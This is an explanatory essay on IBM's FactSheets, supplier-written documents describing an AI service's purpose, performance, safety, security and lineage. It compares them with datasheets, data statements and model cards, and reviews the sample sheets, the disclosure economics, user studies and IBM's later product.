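# IBM's FactSheets: supplier's declarations of conformity for AI services

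## What a supplier's declaration of conformity is, and why IBM proposed one for AI

A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an artificial intelligence service describes the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, and the data and models that went into it. Researchers at IBM proposed the idea in August 2018. They modeled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity (SDoC), a written assurance that manufacturers in many industries give about their own products, and hoped that suppliers of AI services would voluntarily publish something similar.

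The proposal went through three versions. The first was *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues, 2018), a preprint, or paper posted online before journal publication. Its seven authors worked at IBM's laboratories in Yorktown Heights, New York, and Bengaluru, India. The preprint used the term "an SDoC for AI services", but one of the seven, Aleksandra Mojsilović, had already publicly called the documents factsheets in a blog post that VentureBeat covered the same month. An enlarged preprint followed in February 2019, with thirteen authors and "FactSheet" as the working term. The final version, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues), had fourteen authors and appeared in the July/September 2019 issue of the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. It omits two sample FactSheets for invented services, which remain available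 in the preprint.

### How a declaration of conformity works

In an SDoC, a supplier declares that its product meets an existing standard. For example, if a regulator has set rules for how a car's brakes must perform, the manufacturer tests its brakes against those rules and then states in writing, with a responsible person's signature, that they comply. The IBM researchers quote their definition from *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a short note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the note, the supplier can base its declaration on confidence in its own quality control, or on tests that it runs or commissions. It may use an accredited laboratory and mention this, but it doesn't have to. Car makers selling in the United States make their declaration on a permanent label on the vehicle. When the declaration is a separate document,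 Hind and colleagues say it usually includes the maker's name, a version or serial number, the standardized tests, the test conditions and results, a statement of conformity and a signature.

The alternative is third-party certification, in which an independent body tests or audits the product and confirms that it meets the standard. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the difference with American consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires makers and importers to declare that their goods comply with the applicable safety rules. They can do this without independent testing for many products, but children's products must be tested by a laboratory that the commission accepts.

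Under CPSC's guidance, the supplier issues the certificate for both general-use and children's goods, and only the tester differs. *General Certificate of Conformity* says that makers of general-use goods can rely on passing results from their own tests. An outside laboratory tests children's goods, but the maker or importer still writes the certificate and answers for its accuracy. Self-declaration can also be mandatory. Arnold and colleagues describe SDoCs as "often voluntary" and certifications as mandatory, but a company that makes bicycle helmets for adults tests them itself and must still certify them. IBM proposed a declaration that would rely on the supplier's own tests and, at least at first, be voluntary, so it would have less force than the helmet maker's certificate.

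AI may not suit this kind of assurance. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute that the IBM researchers cite, lists the conditions in which an SDoC may be appropriate. They include generally low risks from non-compliance, penalties that deter, some efficient recourse when a product falls short, and an industry that changes fast and has a history of compliance. The AI industry of 2018 was changing fast, but it is hard to argue that it consistently met the other conditions. NIST also warns against relying on SDoCs where technical infrastructure is lacking or where they would compromise health or safety.

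There was also no standard to conform to, which is a more basic requirement. For example, there was no agreed test of how well a service performs when the data it receives in use drifts away from the data it was trained on. Hind and colleagues acknowledged that suppliers, customers and others would have to agree on the tests before anyone could produce meaningful declarations of conformity. Until then, a supplier could usefully disclose facts in a set order by filling in a FactSheet, but it would not be declaring conformity to a standard.

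### What buyers could not find out

IBM uses "AI service" to mean a function that customers reach over the cloud, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For instance, a customer sends a recording of speech and gets back a transcript. The supplier has trained the models beforehand and all the computation happens in the cloud, so the customer doesn't see the models or the computation.

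Buyers of AI services had little information beyond accuracy. Hind and colleagues used Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people look for safety once they have food and shelter, to describe what else buyers would want. Once buyers had accuracy, the equivalent of food and shelter, they would want safety (protection from unintended harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), and then reasons for trust. By 2019, Arnold and colleagues had dropped this comparison and pointed instead to credit applications, judicial decisions and medical recommendations, where people also care whether a service treats groups fairly and whether anyone can explain its output. Researchers were working on these problems, but a supplier that had addressed them in a product had no established way to tell its customers.

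The February 2019 preprint gives two reasons for proposing declarations for AI services but not for ordinary software: ordinary software comes with design documents, flow charts and test plans that customers can consult, while AI services have none of these, and the code of an AI service may be hard to understand. The first reason is weak, because teams that build AI services can write test plans like anyone else, and buyers of closed commercial software often never see the plans behind it. The second is better, because an engineer can read an ordinary program and work out what it will do with a given input, but reading a trained model's millions of numbers gives no comparable insight. The record of how the supplier trained and tested the model therefore matters more.

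### Why document the whole service

Other researchers had already proposed documents describing datasets and, by the time the journal article appeared, models. Arnold and colleagues give three reasons for describing the finished service as well. Their example is a speech translation service, which takes a customer's recording in one language and returns a recording in another. One model turns the speech into text, another translates the text, and a third turns the translation into speech. Another model may analyse sentiment or tone. Each model has its own training data.

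A developer who builds a travel app on this service sends audio to the API and uses the output, without handling any of the four models directly. Even excellent documentation of each model would not describe how the service behaves as a whole.

The people who build an AI service and the people who use it also differ in expertise. Data scientists build the service, while the people who buy it and build on it tend to be software developers, who may not know how to interpret a speech recognizer's error rate. The FactSheets paper argues that the wider this gap is, the more it helps to present the facts in a standard form, as food labels and the Energy Star mark for efficient appliances do.

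The remaining reason is a principle from safety engineering that safe components can form an unsafe system, and a careful designer can build a safe system out of unsafe components. The paper gives no worked case, but we can use the translation service as an example. Suppose the recognizer makes few mistakes but occasionally drops the word "not", and the translator does well on clean written sentences but nobody tested it on faulty transcripts. Even though each model passed its own test, the translator turns a faulty transcript into a fluent sentence, and the synthesizer reads it in a confident voice to a patient who is asking about a drug. Conversely, a mediocre recognizer could be harmless in a service that reads the sentence back and asks the speaker to confirm it.

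This last argument seems to me the strongest in principle, though its wording shows its age. 

The August 2018 version of the paper could compare FactSheets only with documents for datasets. It said that testing a whole service raises matters "not relevant for a dataset in isolation", such as accuracy on new data, explainability and resistance to adversarial attacks (inputs that someone has altered to fool a model). The 2019 article extends the comparison to documents for models but keeps the same three examples. These distinguish a service from a dataset but not from a model, because a tester can examine all three in a single model. A service differs from a model in how its parts interact, and a service that wraps just one model has little such interaction.

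### Datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels and model cards

The datasheet is the oldest of the neighbouring proposals. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues posted the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* on 23 March 2018, five months before the IBM preprint. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and should not use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. One question is whether the individuals in the data consented to its collection and use. The creators read the questions before they collect any data, so they can still change their plans if they find a problem.

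Two other proposals for documenting datasets appeared the same year. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a seven-module label designed to help data specialists choosing a dataset see its flaws before they train a model on it. Software can generate some modules, such as basic statistics, but people have to write others, such as the dataset's origin. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed data statements for collections of speech and writing. A data statement records whose language the collection contains, including their dialect, age and native language, and who labelled it, because a system trained on one population's speech may fail on another's.

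Model cards were proposed in October 2018, after the first IBM preprint. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one-to-two-page record for each trained model, covering its intended use and measured performance. They cared most about breaking the results down by group. Their sample card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

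| Document | Describes | Written by | Intended readers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet (Gebru and colleagues) | One dataset | The dataset's creators | People deciding whether to use the dataset | Motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution, maintenance |
| Dataset nutrition label (Holland and colleagues) | One dataset; the prototype handles tables only | Anyone, partly with software | Data specialists | Origin, variables, statistics, correlations |
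| Data statement (Bender and Friedman) | One collection of language data | Researchers and developers who present or use the data | Developers and users of language technology | Reasons for selection, language variety, speakers, annotators, setting |
| Model card (Mitchell and colleagues) | One trained model | Whoever releases the model | Developers, buyers, policymakers, affected people | Intended use, test data, results by group, ethical considerations |
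| FactSheet (Arnold and colleagues) | One AI service, which may combine several models | The service's supplier | Customers, mostly developers | Purpose, performance, safety, security, lineage |

The boundaries were less clear in practice than in the table. In May 2018, Holland and colleagues described the datasheet proposal as covering commercial APIs and pretrained models as well as datasets. The second sample model card from Mitchell and colleagues covers a toxic-comment classifier that outside developers use through an API. IBM would have called this classifier a service, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend making model cards a standard part of API launches. A model card and a FactSheet for such a product would overlap heavily, but the FactSheet would add questions on security and on lineage, the record of which data, models, settings and tests are behind each version.

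The two groups also disagreed about whether to automate the writing. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to stop and think, and a program that filled in the answers would defeat that purpose. The IBM group found the work so laborious that they hoped to automate nearly all of it as part of building and running the service. Both positions make sense given what each group wanted, since people have to do the reflecting themselves but tend to forget to record every version and test result.

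These documents can be used together. In Hind and colleagues' question list, the supplier states whether each test dataset has a datasheet and attaches it if so. For training data, the supplier can attach a datasheet or a data statement, and if neither exists, it should answer the datasheet's questions itself. A supplier that buys parts from other companies would ideally get a FactSheet for each part and include those in its own. Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models*, saw the attachments as a way for a developer to trace a finished system back to its sources. The list doesn't include a request for model cards, even in the February 2019 version, when Hind and colleagues knew of them. Instead, the supplier describes how it trained its models.

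Mitchell and colleagues mistakenly treat IBM's FactSheets as documentation for datasets. They suggest that a model card could come with a datasheet, a nutrition label, a data statement or a factsheet "describing datasets that the model was trained and evaluated on". Gebru and colleagues, in their revision of January 2020, correctly describe FactSheets as documentation for AI services. A datasheet can also be attached only if someone has written one. In IBM's sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint-checking service, the supplier names the public dataset on which it tested the service and reports that the dataset has no datasheet.

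## What a FactSheet asks and how it is meant to create trust

Arnold and colleagues list forty main questions for suppliers, most of them with follow-ups, in five groups: statement of purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. They offer the list as a starting point and expect higher-stakes services to need fuller answers. Suppliers can skip questions that don't apply to their service and answer "Proprietary" when they don't want to disclose something, usually for competitive reasons.

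### The five groups of questions

Under statement of purpose, the supplier says who it is, describes what the service does and answers the question "What is the intended use of the service output?" It also says in which domains it tested the service, and whether the output goes to a person or straight into another tool. The risk is that customers use a service for a job that nobody designed or tested it for. For example, a developer might take a transcription service tested on business calls and use it for emergency calls.

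For the questions on basic performance, the supplier names its test datasets, describes its testing method, justifies its choice of metrics and gives the results, including how fast the service responds. It also explains how an outsider could verify the figures and says whether anyone has. Without these answers, a customer might rely on an accuracy figure that holds only under the supplier's own test conditions. Arnold and colleagues want each metric broken down by the categories that matter to customers, such as age, region or gender.

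The safety questions cover unintended harm. One is "Are the service outputs explainable and/or interpretable?", and others deal with consent, known biases and whether people harmed by the service have any means of redress. For fairness, the supplier says how it checked each dataset for bias and what it did about any bias it found. A service is fair across groups, in the paper's sense, if some measure of its errors is about equal for groups defined by attributes such as race, gender, caste or religion. Other questions concern dataset shift, which occurs when the data a service receives in use no longer resemble the data its models learned from. This usually makes the service less accurate, so the supplier states how it expects the service to perform on different data and whether the service alerts users when the data have changed.

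The security questions cover deliberate harm, starting with "How could this service be attacked or abused?" The supplier says whether it tested the service against adversarial attacks, which alter the input, often in ways a person wouldn't notice. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, or learn about the model and its data by studying its outputs. Other questions cover how long the supplier keeps usage data and who can see it. The supplier also lists unsuitable applications here, so a customer who reads only the statement of purpose would miss them.

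Under lineage, the supplier names its training datasets, explains how it trained the models, and says when it last updated them and how much their performance changed. These answers matter most after something goes wrong. For example, if a bank's customer complains about a decision made last March, an auditor needs to know which version of the service was running then and what data it was trained on. Arnold and colleagues also want the records to show how often the supplier retrained the service, with what settings, and what prompted each retraining.

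### A sample FactSheet for a fingerprint service

The February 2019 preprint includes a completed FactSheet for Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, an invented company that sells fingerprint checking over the cloud. In the FactSheet's example, a lock manufacturer uses the service at call centers. An employee types a seven-digit number and touches a sensor, and the door opens if the print matches the one stored under that number.

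The service can make two kinds of error: it can let an impostor in or refuse a genuine user. Fingerprint programs typically give each pair of prints a similarity score and accept the pair if the score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also refuses more genuine users. Testers therefore report how many genuine users a program refuses when it accepts a fixed share of impostors. Biometric System Laboratory's *Benchmark area*, a page from the University of Bologna group that runs fingerprint tests, lists the usual measures. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. FMR100, FMR1000 and ZeroFMR are the shares of genuine users refused when the program accepts 1%, 0.1% and none of the impostors. The invented supplier's results look like this as counts:

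| Measure | Result in the sample | Impostors accepted per 1,000 impostor attempts | Genuine users refused per 1,000 genuine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 3.7% | 37 | 37 |
| FMR100 | 6.0% | 10 | 60 |
| FMR1000 | none given | 1 | unknown |
| ZeroFMR | 12.4% | 0 | 124 |

If 1,000 employees signed in each morning, the lock at its strictest setting would refuse about 124 of them on their first try. At the equal error rate it would refuse only 37, but about one impostor in 27 would get in. No impostors got in at the strictest setting during the test, but some might in a longer test.

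These figures don't show how good fingerprint technology is today. For comparison, Biometric System Laboratory's *Result of algorithm MM_FV 12.0 on FV-STD-1.0* reports an equal error rate of 0.010%, or one error in 10,000 attempts, though on a different set of prints.

The supplier names FMR1000 as a metric but gives no result for it. Since a stricter threshold can't reduce the number of genuine users refused, the missing figure must be between 60 and 124 per 1,000, which is a wide range for a lock manufacturer that wants to admit no more than one impostor in 1,000. More seriously, the supplier never says which threshold the live service uses. The service returns only a yes or a no, not a score, so the lock manufacturer can't tell which row of the table applies to its locks.

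The fairness answers have a similar problem. The supplier acknowledges that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labor, and that it has no mechanism for redress. But it tested for differences between groups only on its own employees and other office workers in its building. These adults varied in age, gender and skin tone, and the supplier saw no systematic difference. A test on office workers was unlikely to reveal the difficulty with manual workers that the supplier already knew about. A factory manager considering these locks would learn that workers may have trouble with them, but not how much.

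The supplier answers only "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service for drift, how it trained the models, and when it last updated them. The last answer is odd because the supplier has already dated its current algorithm to April 2010 in the statement of purpose. Arnold and colleagues expect more from a supplier with secrets to protect. In their example, a company that detects fraud in health insurance claims may withhold its algorithm but should still name the algorithm's type and provide sample outputs with explanations.

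Arnold and colleagues say that a real supplier should answer in much more detail than their invented one, so we shouldn't give much weight to any single gap. But the format wouldn't stop a real supplier from leaving the same gaps. The sheet would still be useful to the lock manufacturer, who would learn that no third party has tested the service, that it performs extremely poorly with other types of sensor, and that the supplier did no due diligence of its own on the training data. A careful reader would also notice that the training and test data came from the same public collection, FVC2002. The supplier says it tested on held-out prints, and the buyer could ask for evidence of this.

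### Keeping a FactSheet current

Once a supplier has created a FactSheet, it can add to it but can't remove anything, so a bad test result stays even if the supplier later adds a better one. Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet, and the old versions stay as they were. Arnold and colleagues suggest posting FactSheets automatically to a blockchain or similar ledger that nobody can alter. A customer could then compare how the service performs in use with how it performed during development, and investigate if the two differ.

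The rule against removal protects only results that the supplier has already published, so a supplier can run ten tests and enter only the best three without breaking any rule. The IBM group wanted automation to save labor, but it could also help here if the software recorded every test in a form that others could audit.

The rule about new versions also needs a definition of "change". The preprint's second sample FactSheet is for DataTrendly, an invented company that tracks trending topics on social media and builds a new model for each customer query. The company updates the sheet with each release of the service, about every six months, rather than issuing a new one for every model and therefore every query. This seems reasonable, but the sheet then describes how models are built and can't record the lineage of any particular one.

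A service's FactSheet should also include the FactSheets of any components bought from other companies, so those suppliers have to cooperate even if their other customers don't ask for documentation. Arnold and colleagues expect the market to solve this, as it does in retail, where shops pass their customers' demands on to their own suppliers. This works when the buyer matters to the supplier, as a large retailer does, but a start-up that builds on a speech recognizer from one of the biggest cloud companies probably can't insist on a FactSheet.

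### Why suppliers would publish one

Arnold and colleagues want to start with voluntary FactSheets because suppliers and customers need time to agree on the questions and the format. They also worry that mandatory outside checks on immature requirements could stifle a young industry. They acknowledge that the sheets will initially burden suppliers, but expect customers to reward those who produce them.

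The economic argument for FactSheets draws on Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons". David Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), illustrate the problem with simple numbers. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and buyers who understand this will pay at most $1,000. Nobody sells a good car, even though some buyers would pay more for one than its owner would accept.

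The same could happen with AI services. Suppose one supplier spends heavily on testing for bias and vulnerability to attacks while its competitor spends nothing, and both report the same accuracy. Customers who can't see the difference won't pay for it, so the careful supplier has to absorb the cost, cut back on testing or leave the market.

Disclosure can reverse this. If owners of good cars can prove their quality cheaply, they will, and buyers will conclude that the remaining cars are lemons. The same logic applies when there are many grades of quality. The best sellers disclose first, which lowers buyers' opinion of everyone who has stayed silent, so the next best disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from disclosing. Autor calls this the full disclosure principle. If it held for AI services, customers would treat "Proprietary" as a sign of poor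 quality, and suppliers would avoid writing it.

However, the disclosure has to be credible and cheap. Autor illustrates this with paintings whose value buyers can't judge. A seller's word is useless, because owners of worthless paintings will also say they have masterpieces. An appraisal solves this, but if it costs $5,000, owners of the cheaper paintings won't find it worthwhile, and their paintings will stay unsold. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as remedies. With each, either the seller stands to lose something if the quality is poor or somebody else vouches for it. A FactSheet that a supplier fills in and nobody checks has neither feature, so it can't solve the lemons problem by itself.

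The IBM group's answer is that customers can reproduce the results themselves if each metric is defined precisely enough, which would avoid the "onerous requirement" of third-party testing. In the fingerprint example, an outsider could send the public test images through the same interface that customers use and count the errors. This works well for accuracy and speed, but it doesn't help with facts that only the supplier can observe, such as how it trained the models. Arnold and colleagues also say that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services. These businesses are unlikely to rerun the tests, although they would benefit if someone more capable did so and published the results. The IBM group also mentions that FactSheets could form the basis of service level agreements, in which a supplier commits to a certain standard of service. They raise this in connection with customers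 who misuse a service, but a contract that incorporated the FactSheet could also give customers a claim against a supplier whose figures were false, much like Akerlof's guarantee.

Arnold and colleagues also expect peer pressure to make FactSheets a requirement in practice. Their evidence is *Transparency by Conformity*, a field experiment in which ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues requested public records from American county governments and tested whether knowing that peers had already complied made a difference. It affected both how soon counties first responded and how often they fulfilled the request completely. But in a later and larger experiment, *Can Social Pressure Foster Responsiveness?*, Moy (2020) sent records requests to 1,400 city executives across all fifty states, and mayors who received a message designed to create peer pressure were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to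 respond. Together, the experiments give little reason to count on peer pressure, and both are weak evidence about AI companies, which compete for customers and would be volunteering information that nobody has a legal right to see.

The last stage would be certification by third parties. Arnold and colleagues think this will probably come only for applications with the highest stakes, for regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and for the public sector. This is a broad group, because "enterprise applications" could cover much of what a company like IBM sells.

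### Declaring conformity without a standard

The paper cites Paul Nemitz, an official in the European Commission's justice department, who objects to relying on voluntary action at all. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), he argues that ethics codes and self-regulation must not replace or delay legislation on AI. In his view, unenforceable codes won't resolve conflicts of interest between powerful companies and the public, and companies that fund work on AI ethics are in effect postponing the debate about law. He wants parliaments to decide anything that concerns fundamental rights, though he accepts that companies can contribute to the discussion. He gives the example of seat belts, which industry and automobile clubs fought. He says they halved traffic deaths once the law required them.

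Arnold and colleagues report this objection in a single sentence and don't answer it directly. They do make the fair point that a FactSheet would help suppliers comply with regulations where an industry already has them. A voluntary FactSheet doesn't prevent a legislature from acting, but Nemitz's concern applies if companies start to cite their FactSheets as a reason no law is needed. The supplier's declarations that inspired FactSheets are also less of an alternative to law than the word "voluntary" suggests. A car manufacturer that tests its own brakes, for example, can't choose an easier test than the regulator's.

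In 2019, AI suppliers could choose their own metrics and test conditions. There was no standard way to score errors, even within one field of application, or to estimate how often a model would make them on new data. There was also no agreed test for dataset shift and no fixed threshold for fairness, and methods for certifying defenses against adversarial attacks were not yet practical. Arnold and colleagues say suppliers shouldn't choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they might pick ones that make the service look good. Yet their question list lets the supplier choose both, and the supplier only has to "briefly justify the choice".

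DataTrendly picks several measures of forecasting error for its FactSheet and tests its own service on a set of the year's popular topics. The FactSheet links to the company's annual reports instead of giving accuracy figures, and its only performance figure is a maximum response time of two seconds. People who aren't customers can check only the data the company chooses to release. If a competitor used other measures and topics, a buyer might not be able to tell from the two FactSheets which service was better.

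The fingerprint sample is more informative because fingerprint researchers already had a common test. The organizers of FVC2002 had specified the images and metrics, so a reader can see that the FMR1000 result is missing. In the benchmarks now run by the Biometric System Laboratory, the laboratory tests the programs that developers submit, so developers can't leave out a result they dislike. But this is third-party testing, which the IBM group hoped to avoid in most cases.

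Arnold and colleagues respond to the lack of standards by arguing that FactSheets would change as testing matured. Suppliers would first describe their own tests, then refer to standard procedures once the field had codified them for performance, drift, explainability and resistance to attack. At that point a FactSheet could become a declaration of conformity in the ordinary sense. This is plausible for performance and resistance to known attacks, where testers can count errors, but less so for explainability, because Arnold and colleagues say that interpretability has no satisfactory quantitative definition and may never have one.

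## How IBM put FactSheets into practice

IBM's researchers wrote their sample FactSheets for fictional companies, so they could invent the answers. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when real developers tried to fill one in.

### What developers found difficult

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about how they documented models and what they might use a FactSheet for. Three wanted to compare models. One had inherited a model that did badly on new data and wanted to know how its makers had built it. Another had to explain models to a manager with no background in statistics.

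Next, nine developers at IBM each received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions, based on the list from Arnold and colleagues, and wrote one for a model or service of their own. The researchers told them to write for people searching a marketplace for a model, and let them add or drop questions. Six of the nine later returned for one-hour sessions with a form of only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because they recurred often in the first round. The developers liked the shorter form but still found the work difficult and slow, so length can't have been the only problem.

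Developers had forgotten how they transformed their training data, or which settings they tried before the final model. In one case, a data scientist had reduced a dataset of only 1,000 rows from 25 columns to 12. Even with the data scientist's help, it took several hours over two days to find the notebook (a file that mixes code with notes) that contained the steps. If an auditor asked about a model after its data scientist had left, the company might never recover the steps.

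Most developers also answered that the question about bias wasn't applicable because they assumed bias wouldn't be an issue for their model, even when further questions from the researchers showed that it might be. Hind and colleagues warn that even developers who know how to measure bias may reply only that the training data contain no protected attributes, such as race. But a model can pick up the same differences from something correlated with race, such as an address. A buyer who reads "not applicable" can't tell whether the developer investigated bias and ruled it out or never considered it.

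Developers also didn't know who would read the FactSheet. A tester and a regulator need different information, and developers who knew a model well tended to omit what seemed obvious to them. The researchers found two exceptions where the readers were known. In human resources, a specific group of managers reviews the yearly updates to models that recommend salaries. In finance, separate teams write documents of around 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they know.

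A sample of nine developers at one company can't show how common these problems are, but the researchers had little reason to exaggerate problems with their own proposal.

### From one form to a seven-step method

In 2020 the group gave up on a single form for all FactSheets. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, drew on FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, in fields from translation to crop yields, and concluded that "one size does not fit all". Someone validating a model before release needs to know how the data was cleaned, while a business owner wants to know whether the model is meeting its targets. A FactSheet in a regulated industry might run to a hundred pages, but a start-up selling a component that detects sentiment in text might need to give little more than its purpose, inputs and outputs.

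They therefore proposed that organizations write their own FactSheet templates, each a set of questions for a particular kind of FactSheet. A small team inside the organization does this in seven steps:

1. Interview the consumers, the people who will use the FactSheet, about the decisions they make and how much they already know.
2. Interview the producers, who will supply the facts, about what they know that nobody else does.
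3. Draft the template.
4. Fill it in as a trial, to find questions that are unclear or missing.
5. Have the real producers fill it in for an actual model.
6. Go through the result with consumers, item by item, and ask what is missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. Repeat the process for other readers and purposes.

Richards and colleagues suggest starting by talking to one person in each role for half an hour. This should help developers learn what their readers need, but it won't help developers remember what they did to their data.

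Two templates illustrate the method. The first is for the Model Asset eXchange, IBM's open-source catalog of models, where developers look for models to build into their own products. Its ten questions are almost the same as those the six developers answered in 2019. The second is for an imaginary city whose AI ethics board has to decide whether to allow a service that a developer has built with an object detector from the catalog. The service sorts residents' phone photos of graffiti, broken glass and other damage, then sends out the right repair crew.

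| Model Asset eXchange template | City ethics board template (published part) |
|---|---|
| What the model is for | What the service does |
| The domain it was designed for | — |
| Training data | Training data, including distributions |
| Information about the model | Classes of model used |
| Inputs and outputs | — |
| Accuracy, bias, robustness and dataset shift | All possible issues of bias and fairness, even if the training data have no protected attributes |
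| Test set | Test data, including distributions |
| Where the model does well | — |
| Where the model does poorly | Inputs the service will handle poorly |
| Whether users can get an explanation of its decisions | — |
| — | Data handling, in detail |
| — | Compliance with the EU's data protection law, in detail |

The board asks about data handling because someone could probably trace a photo to the phone's owner. Its question about bias is broader because a service can be unfair without using any protected attribute. For example, if damage is harder to detect in photos of crowded streets, the city might send more repair crews to affluent areas, which are less crowded.

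The catalog's FactSheet for the object detector is much more candid than the invented fingerprint company's. It reports that even the mildest random noise or blur cut the stability of the model's output to about half, and that a simple adversarial attack often succeeded. It also says that nobody tested the model for dataset shift or fully evaluated it for any bias other than gender bias. This information would be very useful to a city that expects blurry photos. But IBM was giving the model away, so it had less to lose from admitting these weaknesses than a company that sells its service.

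### A trial in healthcare

*Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) describes how an AI organization in healthcare tried the method on four models over three months. One model helps investigators find the insurance policies relevant to cases of fraud in Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes. Another predicts deaths in hospital, a third predicts complications of surgery, and the fourth identifies groups whose health would improve with better social circumstances.

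The researchers interviewed the six people who wrote the FactSheets, one of them twice, and ten consumers. The writers had finished only two FactSheets by then, so seven of the consumers judged the one for the fraud model and three judged the one for the hospital deaths model.

Each writer spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet. These figures are per person, although Piorkowski and colleagues, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, give them as the time needed for a whole FactSheet. The two writers of the fraud FactSheet spent 39 hours in total and the three writers of the hospital one spent 33, not counting the consumers' time. In December 2021, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues had reported in *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* on trials with three teams at IBM, where writers also spent up to 24 hours. About half of that time went on getting feedback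 from consumers and revising.

Interviewing consumers first seems worth the time. One writer skipped this step and worked from an example on IBM's website, then had to rewrite much of the FactSheet.

Nine of the ten consumers preferred the FactSheet to earlier documentation. The tenth already knew the existing documents for the hospital model, which was on its 21st version. Consumers mostly liked having everything in one place. The regulatory specialist expected to avoid three meetings with five or six people, and a consultant could copy an approved description straight into a client's document. But seven of the ten still found something missing:

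| Consumer | Main information still missing |
|---|---|
| Domain expert, consultant, database administrator | Nothing |
| Product manager | Existing customers and deployments, pricing, more on how the model differs from competitors |
| Regulatory specialist | Known risks and what the team did about them, costs and benefits, how to interpret the metrics |
| Customer-facing employee (fraud model) | What the metrics mean for the business, which scores are good or bad |
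| Business analyst | Which scores are good or bad |
| Researcher | Data sources, cleaning and limitations, training details, definitions of bias and explainability |
| Data scientist | Past evaluations, customer feedback, possible improvements |
| Customer-facing employee (hospital model) | An evaluation specific to the customer |

The requests hardly overlap, which supports the argument that different readers need different facts. The regulatory specialist's requests are the most worrying, because known risks are among the first things a FactSheet should cover.

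The study is small, and the people who ran it had developed the method. Hind also led IBM's FactSheets project. A bigger limitation is that they compared the new FactSheets only with scattered older documents, not with a FactSheet based on a fixed list of questions. Consumers might have been just as pleased with any document that put everything in one place. The writers also reused the fraud model's template for the other three models with little extra work, so one form can cover different kinds of models, at least within one organization.

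The study also measured opinions and did not check whether the facts were correct or whether readers made better decisions. Everyone interviewed belonged to the organization, so the results show that FactSheets can help colleagues work together, but not that they help a buyer trust a supplier.

### What tailoring costs

Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the seven-step method won't lead organizations to a single template, so FactSheets made with it lose the common standard that makes suppliers' declarations of conformity comparable. Suppose two companies offer our imaginary city a service for sorting photos of damage. One company's template covers performance on blurry photos, and the other's covers only accuracy on a standard set of clear ones. Both FactSheets may suit the readers they were designed for, but the city can't use them to decide which service is better.

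Tailoring also weakens the economic argument for disclosure, which relies on buyers noticing when a supplier declines to answer. A supplier that writes its own questions can leave out any it doesn't want to answer, and buyers may not notice. The method includes asking consumers and producers about possible harms, but the supplier still decides what goes into the template.

Half the data scientists in the 2019 interviews wanted to compare models, and three of the ten consumers in the healthcare study wanted to know more about how the model differed from competing models. An organization can meet the data scientists' need by using one template for all its models, but it can't make other organizations use the same template.

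Piorkowski and colleagues suggest a compromise they call "base plus extensions". Every FactSheet would cover the same basic facts, such as the model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, and extensions would add information for particular fields and readers. This seems sensible, but the basic facts mostly describe the model, and buyers also need comparable test results to choose between suppliers. Someone other than the supplier would probably have to set the common questions, as a coalition of US public agencies later did with the GovAI FactSheet.

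### From research project to IBM product

Dobrin (2020) announced on 9 December that IBM planned to build FactSheets into Watson Studio, its software for developing models, during 2021. Customers would choose a template, and the software would collect facts throughout a model's life and then produce reports for different readers. *Introducing AI Factsheets on Cloud Pak for Data as a Service* (Sabhlok, 2022) presented the resulting product on the cloud version of IBM's data platform. According to IBM (2022), AI Factsheets could also collect information about models on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms.

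The product serves a different purpose from the original proposal. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* describes a workflow in which a model's owner requests it, a developer builds it, a validator tests it, a risk officer may approve it and an engineer deploys it. These people will usually work for the same company, which uses the factsheet to track its own models. The company can export a report for outsiders, but the software doesn't require it to publish one.

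Customers can also tailor the product's reports by uploading their own templates, as IBM's *Generating reports for factsheets and model use cases (AI Factsheets)* explains. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* calls factsheets "nutritional labels" for models, but shoppers can compare nutrition labels because food companies can't design their own.

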